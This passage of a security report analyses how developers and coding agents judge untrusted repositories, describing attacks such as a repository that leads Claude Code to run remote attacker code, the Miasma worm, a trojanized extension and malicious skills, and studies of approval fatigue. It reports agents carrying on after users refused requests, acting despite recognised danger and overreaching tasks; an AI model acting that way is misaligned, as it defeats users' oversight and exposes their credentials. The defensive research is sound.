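Checking for such a link takes a few seconds and can greatly change the estimated risk of a package. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 packages is malicious and, purely for illustration, that 10% of malicious packages have the link. A package without the link then has about a 1 in 96 chance of being malicious, and a package with it has about a 1 in 9,100 chance, which is still above the 1 in 17,000 threshold. But attackers can easily add a link. If every malicious package had one, the chance for a package with a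 link would return to roughly 1 in 1,000, and relying on the link would no longer make developers safer.

Judging packages by their stars doesn't change their quality, but attackers can adapt to whatever developers check. Reputation is therefore a good way to choose between packages that do the same job, but a much poorer reason to run one without a sandbox.

Developers could keep the convenience of relying on reputation if a real review backed it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry meeting where participants wanted large platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish sets of open-source libraries that the platforms had vetted and audited. Small teams could then adopt those libraries without evaluating each one themselves. This would help with well-known packages, but probably not with an obscure repository a developer has just found.

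### The missing evidence on whole repositories

An agent's task often begins with that kind of repository, but there is very little evidence on how developers judge one. The surveys cover packages, and the experiments cover patches, short changes or AI suggestions. A reviewer who concentrates on the program itself could easily skip the build files, test scripts and settings, which can be just as dangerous as the program's code. No controlled study seems to have tested which repositories developers are willing to run when given a mix of harmless and hostile ones.

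*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines a similar case, repositories that host machine-learning models. Some models load only if the user allows the repository's own code to run, through a setting such as `trust_remote_code`. The researchers collected 612 relevant posts, issues and code changes from GitHub, Stack Overflow and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and analysed what developers found difficult or misunderstood. This material can show why the setting confuses people, but not how often they turn it on for a hostile repository, because people who never thought about the risk had no reason to post.

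The findings on packages may not apply to unfamiliar repositories. Developers might examine an unfamiliar repository more closely than a package with millions of downloads, because there are fewer signs that it can be trusted, or less closely, because they only want to try it once.

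## When a trusted-looking repository or package is hostile

Documented attacks partly make up for the missing experiments. They show what developers could see before the code ran and why it seemed safe. They can't show how often hostile code fools developers, since nobody counts the people who looked at a repository and left it alone. Accounts of attacks also rarely discuss isolation levels, so we mostly have to infer which level would have limited the loss.

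### A repository that looks harmless

A repository can be hostile without containing the command that does the damage. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates this with a project built for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI products. A developer who inspected the project would have found ordinary installation notes, a Python package and a short set-up script.

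The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the packages, tried the program and got an error message containing the command to run next, which it ran. The set-up script then fetched text from a source the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker a command line under the developer's account. The developer's terminal showed two routine progress messages.

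This was a demonstration, so nobody lost anything. A real attacker would have had every credential in the developer's environment and could have set up a way to regain access later. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they tried the attack, so its success rate is unknown.

They go too far in arguing that no scanner would catch the attack and no human reviewer would see it. The repository contains the script that executes whatever text it fetches, and a reviewer who understood the script would realise that its author could make the machine do anything. But the reviewer couldn't find out what the text would be on the day the script ran. The attacker can change it without touching the repository, so a review that finds harmless text on Monday doesn't show that the text will be harmless on Tuesday.

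Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. This would help only if the tool keeps the text it displayed and runs that exact copy.

A process sandbox with a closed network would probably have been enough here. The connection to the attacker would have failed or triggered a request to approve an unfamiliar host, whereas a microVM with an open network and the developer's keys inside would still have leaked the keys. But Claude Code may retry the failed command outside its sandbox, and a developer who just wants the project to start might well approve the retry.

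### An official publisher

The repository in the demonstration was unknown, but the Miasma worm arrived in packages from Red Hat, a large business-software company that developers had good reason to trust. On 29 May 2026 an attacker used a compromised GitHub account to put malicious code into the packages, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Red Hat identified 32 affected packages. The security company Socket counted 96 malicious versions, according to Masiero's *Mini Shai-Hulud clone Miasma targets Red Hat*.

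Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026) explained that the backdoored packages looked safe because they came through an npm channel reserved for Red Hat. Checking the publisher's name or reputation would not have helped a developer, since both were genuine.

Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) describes malicious code that ran during package installation. The code collected developer and cloud credentials and tried to spread to other packages the victim could publish.

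It is unclear how many people the packages affected. Snyk, which sells security tools, puts their combined downloads at roughly 80,000 a week and concludes that the danger extended well beyond Red Hat. Red Hat doesn't say how many machines were infected, but describes the packages as components for its own web console that customers would not be expected to download. These accounts are compatible because automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly, so 80,000 downloads could come from a fairly small number of organisations.

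No Red Hat product included a malicious version. Red Hat's publication process also strips installation scripts from packages before they reach the console, which works even if nobody recognises a package as hostile. The attack didn't test this protection because Red Hat released no new version of the console during those days.

Miasma could also run without an installation. The attacker altered configuration files so that the worm would infect other developers who opened the project folders. Editors, coding agents and package managers read these files, and some run code from them when a folder opens, an agent session starts or the tests run. SafeDep believes that almost nobody reviews them. Its *Config Files That Run Code* counts 121 affected source repositories. In one, the change that introduced the worm looked like a routine dependency update from an automated GitHub account. A developer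 could safely clone an affected repository, but installing its packages or running its tests risked infection.

Keeping credentials out of the project's reach would have limited the loss most. A list of permitted hosts would have helped less than usual, because the worm sent stolen secrets to public repositories on GitHub, a host many such lists allow. A process sandbox around shell commands might not have covered the worm at all, since Claude Code's hooks and local helper programs run outside it.

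A better choice would have been to run the editor, the agent and the project together in a container or microVM with no keys for publishing packages. But if the project folder were shared with the host, the altered configuration files could still start the worm when the developer next opened the folder in an editor on the host.

### What a trust prompt can settle

Most tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before acting on its configuration files, so whether a worm runs can depend on that one answer. Some coding agents have run code from a repository as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, or on build servers with no prompt, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* and Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files*.

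Help Net Security describes tests by the security company Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line versions of Cursor and Copilot. In all four, the default answer to the prompt was to trust the folder. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the helper programs that the project would start, Cursor's mentioned such programs in general terms, and the other two did not mention them.

Anthropic declined Adversa's report, reasoning that a user who accepts the prompt consents to everything the project contains, so the code that runs afterwards is not a flaw. Adversa accepts that principle but doubts that the prompt tells people what they are agreeing to. The objection is persuasive, especially because an earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code. That version also let the user trust the folder without starting the helper programs, an option that Anthropic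 later removed.

Administrators can block the automatic start for a whole company, but Alex Polyakov, Adversa's technology chief, says he rarely sees them do it. npm's decision to disable installation scripts by default is the clearest fix so far. It blocks one of Miasma's routes but doesn't stop code that starts when a folder opens.

A clearer trust prompt would help only up to a point, because developers must say they trust an unfamiliar project before an agent can help them inspect it. VS Code's restricted mode lets them browse the files first, but without the agent. Their answer matters much less if they open the folder in an isolated environment with no credentials, since an attacker would have little to steal if they trusted the project by mistake.

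### A familiar extension

Red Hat traced its breach to malware in a VS Code extension, which had compromised the GitHub account. Extensions are add-on programs for a code editor, and most coding agents offer one. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor estimates in *An update on our recent security incident* that at most 5,000 users received it.

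Those users saw the correct name in the marketplace built into their editor. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the package matched the genuine one except for a single file. The malicious code ran after the editor started, even if the developer never opened a hostile project or gave the agent a task. Some users already had the extension and were only updating it, so they had even less reason to look closely.

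Specialists at OpenSourceMalware also misjudged the source. They reported that attackers had compromised the official extension on Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's marketplace. Cursor later found that Open VSX never had the malware. The attacker had used a stolen credential to put it directly into the store of extension copies that Cursor served. A developer who checked the extension on Open VSX would therefore have found only the genuine version.

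The attack began with an access key exposed by Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. The key gave access to past coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained credentials, and the attacker used those credentials to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. A sandbox on those customers' machines would not have protected a credential that the agent had already sent in a session.

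The extension did less damage than it could have. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it sent the attacker details such as the user's name, public IP address and the names, but not the values, of environment variables. It also tried to set up lasting access to the machine, but this failed on most computers because the malicious code contained errors and the step needed administrator rights. The ordinary separation between user and administrator accounts therefore limited the damage. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials and warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

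A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have helped, because an extension runs as part of the editor. Preventing the extension from accessing the user's files would have required isolating the whole editor, for example in a virtual machine. A developer who picks an isolation level by each task's risk would have had no reason to do that, because the danger didn't come from any task.

### Forged popularity

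Other attackers imitate extensions without breaking into a marketplace. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* advises companies that install extensions automatically to reject those from unverified publishers. That would stop many counterfeits but probably would not have stopped the copy in Cursor's marketplace, which carried Anthropic's name. TechRepublic also points out that an extension removed from the marketplace keeps running on machines that already have it.

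Download counts are easy to forge. In 2025 attackers put malicious extensions on Open VSX, which were reportedly downloaded 35,800 times. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) argues that this figure overstates the number of people affected, because the attackers used bots and other tactics to make the extensions more visible. The foundation runs the registry and has an interest in a low figure, but its explanation is plausible. Forged downloads make a malicious extension look popular and later make its victims hard to count.

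Attackers can also buy GitHub stars. The stars that Shen and Sood bought did not detectably increase downloads, but bought stars might still reassure someone who has already found the repository, for instance through a link in a message.

A recommendation from the editor may influence users more than either signal. Several editors based on VS Code recommended extensions that didn't exist on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered the missing names. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how the security company registered some of them first and uploaded harmless placeholders. One had no icon and was described as a placeholder, yet it got more than 500 installs. Koi had no comparison group, but so many people probably wouldn't have installed it without the recommendation.

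### Skills that change what an agent does

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Developers share skills much as they share packages. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) cites a registry study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 1 in 627.

This is somewhat higher than the roughly 1 in 1,000 that Montaruli and colleagues found among scanned PyPI packages, though the methods differ. A developer who installed ten skills at random would have about a 1 in 63 chance of getting a malicious one. People don't choose skills at random, so the real chance could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the count includes only confirmed malicious skills.

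A skill can also raise the risk without being malicious. Sanko and Tian examined 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub and estimated that about 88,000, or one in seventeen, contained an instruction that loosened human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking. Most of these instructions were probably meant to save time, but an agent told not to ask also won't ask before acting on a prompt injection. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied in all circumstances, not just in a setting such as automated testing.

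The figure of 88,000 is approximate because the estimate for whole skills depends on an automated detector that missed 39% of the loosening instructions in a test set. Of the instructions it flagged, 30% were false alarms. The researchers also found that the instructions spread mainly by copying. Half of all copies of skills with these instructions belonged to 2.4% of the skill families that contained them, so a few authors can affect many agents.

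Agents don't reliably protect their users from risky skills. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request. Of the skills, 139 were outright malicious and 124 were dangerous only in some circumstances, for example when the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. They tested the agents in a sandbox with imitation credentials and services.

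Even the safest combination of agent software and model carried out unsafe actions in about 17% of cases, and the worst did so in 53%. Sometimes the agent identified the danger and went ahead anyway. The researchers chose skills that were risky, so these rates don't show the chance of harm from an ordinary skill. Newer models have also succeeded those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

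A sandbox is more useful here than an instruction to be careful. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the agent's software enforces from those that exist only as written instructions. A skill can cancel a written instruction with one sentence, but it can't make the operating system open a blocked file. It can still encourage the agent to look for a way around the block or to ask the user for more access.

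### A task from a recruiter

Attackers can also send hostile code directly to the people they want to rob. In *North Korean "WaterPlum," commonly referred to as “Contagious Interview,” cyber actor group*, Australia's edition of a joint government advisory, ASD's ACSC warns of a group that targets IT professionals through fake jobs. Other agencies behind the warning include the FBI, Japan's National Police Agency and two German intelligence services, according to gHale's *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (2026).

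The group's members pose as prospective employers and have infected more than 30,000 devices, according to Starks (2026) in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*. The infection happens during a fake test, as Woollacott (2026) explains in *Freelance tech pros beware*. One supposed recruiter's message, quoted in Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026), begins "I would like to verify your technical abilities" and asks the applicant to download a file and complete a task.

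The request seems safe because real employers make it all the time. It also puts pressure on applicants, who may lose the chance of a job if they refuse to run the code or ask too many questions about it. In June 2026, *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) described similar attacks by another group with likely links to North Korea.

The attackers stole at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (The Hacker News, 2026). They took funds or credentials from 7,000 wallets, according to *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026). That averages about $360 per infected device or $1,530 per wallet, though a few large thefts may account for much of the total. The averages exclude the value of other stolen information, including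 anything that gave access to a victim's employer.

Even the lower losses would justify strong isolation. The microVM in the earlier example costs an extra $2 and prevents 85% of the loss. If an applicant stands to lose $1,530, it is worth using when the chance of a hostile test exceeds about 1 in 650. The chance could easily be higher than that for a test from a recruiter the applicant has never met.

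Isolation is also easier here than in the other cases. A coding test is a short, separate project that needs none of the applicant's own files, wallets or credentials, so it can run in a microVM or rented machine that starts empty and is deleted afterwards. An agent's process sandbox would be a poor substitute because it wouldn't protect an applicant who started the test by hand.

### The cases compared

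The last column gives the weakest arrangement that would probably have prevented most of the loss, judging by what each attack needed.

| Case | Why it looked safe | When the code ran | Known loss | What would have limited it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0DIN demonstration | Ordinary project with no harmful command in its files | During set-up, when the agent followed an error message | None, as there were no victims | Process sandbox with a closed network |
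| Miasma | Official Red Hat packages and routine-looking changes | At installation, or when a developer opened the folder | Credentials; 32 packages and 121 repositories affected, number of victims unknown | Container holding the editor and agent, with no valuable credentials |
| Claude Code extension | Correct name in Cursor's own marketplace | After the editor started | Machine details from at most 5,000 users; remote access mostly failed | Virtual machine around the whole editor |
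| Fake job interviews | Normal request from an apparent employer | During the coding test | More than 30,000 devices infected and at least $10.71 million stolen | MicroVM or separate machine with no wallets or credentials |

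## Asking the user to approve each action

A developer who has chosen too loose an isolation level may still be able to prevent harm if the agent asks before it acts. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found similar permission prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. But prompts can make up for a wrong level only if people refuse most of the dangerous requests.

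### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. It published the result in August 2026, when it announced that a classifier would review actions in Claude Code by default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

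The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

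People also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so some of the drop could reflect differences between testers. For example, those who got through the most prompts may have read them least.

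The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Developers might be more careful on a laptop that holds their own keys. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which also usually makes people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, but to match the classifier, developers on their own machines would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

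Anthropic also sells the product it was testing and used the result to justify a new default. It doesn't list the commands or give a false alarm rate for the experiment. A judge that refused everything would have caught 100%, so the 89% catch rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. This omission matters less for the testers, because a 13.6% catch rate is poor however few false alarms they raised. Both catch rates would probably be lower for commands that were not clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately stress-tested the classifier on ambiguous cases.

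Another experiment, which tested a product Anthropic was not involved in, supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the original request.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are much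 higher than the risk in an ordinary session.

### How little prompts change the choice of level

Approval prompts reduce r, the share of the loss that gets through. If a process sandbox lets through 90% of the loss and the user refuses a fraction c of the dangerous requests, the sandbox and prompts together let through 0.90 × (1 − c) of the loss. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a microVM without prompts costs an extra $2 per task and lets through 5% of a $40,000 loss.

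| Dangerous requests the user refuses | r for the process sandbox with prompts | Break-even probability for the microVM |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0.90 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 5%, like testers after 50 prompts | 0.86 | about 1 in 16,100 |
| 13.6%, like the average tester | 0.78 | about 1 in 14,600 |
| 89%, like the classifier | 0.10 | about 1 in 980 |

If users catch dangerous steps at the rate the testers did, a developer who would need the microVM without approval prompts will almost always still need it with them. The table also overstates how much prompts help, because it assumes that every dangerous step appears in one.

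It also leaves out the time that prompts take. Fifty prompts at ten seconds each take more than eight minutes. If the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, that costs about $14, seven times the microVM's extra cost. In this example, a microVM without prompts is cheaper than a process sandbox with careful approval, even if the chance of hostile code is zero. Clicking through the prompts without reading them would be quicker but would protect against very little.

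### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which sees this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But people should approve nearly all prompts if most are harmless, and Anthropic concedes that most are probably for safe, routine commands.

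The reply is correct as far as it goes. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, f the false alarm rate and c the catch rate. The share that users approve is then

`(1 − d) × (1 − f) + d × (1 − c)`

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and that users reject 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they want the agent to do something else. Users would approve 96.9% of prompts if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0% if they caught none. The approval rate is practically the same either way, so it can't show how well people review.

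The experiment can, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. It also suggests that part of the problem is that most prompts are harmless. Someone who has approved hundreds of safe commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so between 24% and 48% of users have rules that let an agent do almost anything without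 asking.

At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Users might pay more attention to these, since the people who dislike prompts most have turned them off and allow rules have removed many of the routine ones.

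As they gain experience, some users apparently switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. New Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Stepping in can correct an agent that is going in the wrong direction, but it comes too late to stop a command that steals a key in a second.

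### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It results from habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that has no consequences. A developer who reads forty prompts and finds nothing wrong will read the forty-first more quickly.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% reported reading permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that clicking something every ten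 seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

The respondents described their own habits, so the true share of careful readers may be much lower. Nearly half said they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. Some people may also read a command carefully without understanding what it does.

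Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem much more likely to scrutinize the actions they approve. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some developers probably think of code as the product they are responsible for and commands as just steps towards it, although a command can do damage that never appears in the code.

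These figures may overstate how careless developers are, because they count anyone who often approved just one of the seven types of action without close review. Developers do distinguish between risks to some extent, but even for reading secrets and other sensitive files, 21% often approved without close review. That was the lowest share for any type, and the highest was 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

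Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The comparison group had only 46 people and the sample was not representative, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it also doesn't support the idea that warning developers about attacks will make them read prompts.

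Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types. People who gave their agents more autonomy tended to check the remaining requests less closely.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, but showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough to make them good at judging each one.

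The number of actions to supervise is also growing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week.

### Prompts that do not show the danger

A prompt normally shows the command the agent wants to run, which may reveal little about what the command will do. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both.

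The reports show that a prompt can fail even when the user is paying attention. They can't show how well prompts work overall, because people rarely report a command that they read, understood and refused. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the result. It also included an option to skip future approvals for the editing command. A developer would need some time to work out that the commands were harmless. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a project's set-up script authorises whatever the script contains.

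The attacks described earlier would mostly have looked routine too. The hostile Red Hat packages needed only an ordinary installation command, and the 0DIN repository needed only what seemed to be the next set-up step. The malicious Claude Code extension would not have triggered a permission prompt, and neither would a recruiter's coding test that the applicant started by hand.

Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, raises a similar case in his commentary on Anthropic's announcement (2026). A project's instructions could tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper could be malicious. He doubts that any version of the classifier could protect against this. A human reviewer would see the same innocent-looking command and probably do no better. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval, but he prefers to run agents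 without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Approval prompts would be easier to judge if they described an action's effects. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user has reviewed them. Suppose a build command starts a hidden script that tries to read the developer's SSH key. An ordinary prompt would appear before the build, and most people would approve it. YoloFS lets the build start, blocks the attempt to read the key and prompts the user about that file, which is much easier to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and needed fewer interactions with the user.

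*Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes a similar approach with an automated approver, which judges each command by its effects in a sandboxed trial run. Both designs need a boundary that contains the command while a person or program reviews its effects. They make approval more informative by adding isolation, so they don't help a developer who wants to use prompts instead of isolation.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

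Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

A plan describes the intended work in ordinary words, so developers can compare it with what they wanted without interpreting a shell command. It also usually arrives before the work begins, when developers are still thinking about the task and can easily change direction. A permission prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else, and refusing it may stop the job halfway.

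The rejections probably have little to do with safety. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

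The agent may also influence people more than this figure suggests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts an agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options at each of several decisions, with the option picked by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, and the task didn't involve security. But a developer who rejects some plans could still accept an agent's judgement that a repository is safe, especially if the agent argues for it well.

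Reviewing plans helps more against agent error than against hostile code. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 cases and went beyond the scope of the task in 50. A developer who reviews the plan could catch some of these mistakes in time. But a plan to install the packages and run the tests reads the same whether or not one of the packages is malicious. The developer can at least see from the plan that the task will run third-party code, so plan review is a better time to choose an isolation level than a prompt in the middle of the work.

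### When approval and isolation fail together

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of those who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees also said they pay less attention there. This is often sensible, because a bad deletion in a disposable container does little harm.

Approving requests freely becomes dangerous when the developer is wrong about the isolation. For example, someone who doesn't notice that Claude Code's sandbox failed to start will approve requests more freely because they assume it is running. The same could happen with a microVM that contains a valuable key and has an open network. Careful approval is unlikely to compensate for a level that is too loose, because people are likely to be least careful when they mistakenly believe the level is tight.

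Approval prompts can also lead people to loosen the isolation level. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that either blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed, and they observe that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off completely. Users may turn off other protections too. One Cursor user disabled file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

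Even a refusal may not stop the agent from doing what the user refused. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Agents often look for another way to finish a task, which is usually what the user wants. But refusing a command blocks only that command, whereas a sandbox can hide a file from every command run inside it.

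### When a prompt is still worth showing

Some dangerous actions are part of the job, such as changing a production database or publishing a new version of a package. No isolation level can prevent the harmful version of such an action while allowing the useful one, because the difference lies in what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that people must therefore stay involved. Users leave out context when they describe a task, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it.

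They also point out that every product they examined kept people involved in some way and none relied on a model alone to judge safety. The second point was soon out of date, because four months after their survey ended in April 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier would replace most approval prompts by default. Their argument about missing context doesn't depend on what vendors do, though.

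Wang and colleagues want to improve the prompts rather than reduce human involvement. They compare the problem to browser warnings about insecure websites, which designers improved by simplifying the language, showing the warnings less often and making the safe choice automatic. The comparison is reasonable, but their claim that users click through more than 90% of these warnings without reading them is doubtful, because the work they cite for it is about security analysts' views on alarms.

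Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to an engineer who is about to change a live database, because the testers had no warning that a dangerous command might appear, and it came in the middle of a long series of harmless ones. When Braz and colleagues told code reviewers to look for security problems, the odds of finding a flaw rose about eightfold.

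People might therefore do much better with a few prompts that appear only for serious actions and explain the consequences. No experiment seems to have tested this with coding agents and real developers, but Wang and colleagues cite RTBAS, a system that asks for confirmation only when an action seems risky. In controlled experiments, it prevented all targeted attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. A tool that works this way needs some way to identify which actions are serious enough to ask about before the user sees any of them.

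## Setting the rules in advance

Someone can also set a rule for a whole class of work before any task begins, specifying how tightly to confine an agent or which actions it may take. The rule applies as strictly to the hundredth task as to the first, and it only has to be right on average. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 unfamiliar repositories a year, ten of them hostile. With the figures from the earlier microVM example, running every repository in a microVM costs $200,000 and prevents $340,000 of losses, even though nobody can tell which ten are hostile.

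Vendors, administrators and users can all set such rules, but they know different things. A vendor knows what its sandbox can block and can learn from mistakes across many customers, but it doesn't know what is on a particular laptop. An administrator knows which credentials and data the staff can reach, and so can usually estimate L best. Only the user knows what the task is and how they found the repository, but a user who writes a rule in advance doesn't yet know what they will clone.

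Whoever sets the rule has not yet seen the code. The rule therefore has to rely on a proxy for the risk that software can easily check, such as the type of folder or where a file came from. It fails whenever the proxy is misleading, and attackers can sometimes make it so.

### When users write the rules

Many Claude Code users already write allow rules, presumably to see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether rules about an action's consequences, such as spending money, protect people better than prompts do. The experiment took its 113 participants about 11 minutes on average. All were US residents who worked outside the software industry.

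Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant sorted out the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these jobs. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
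- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

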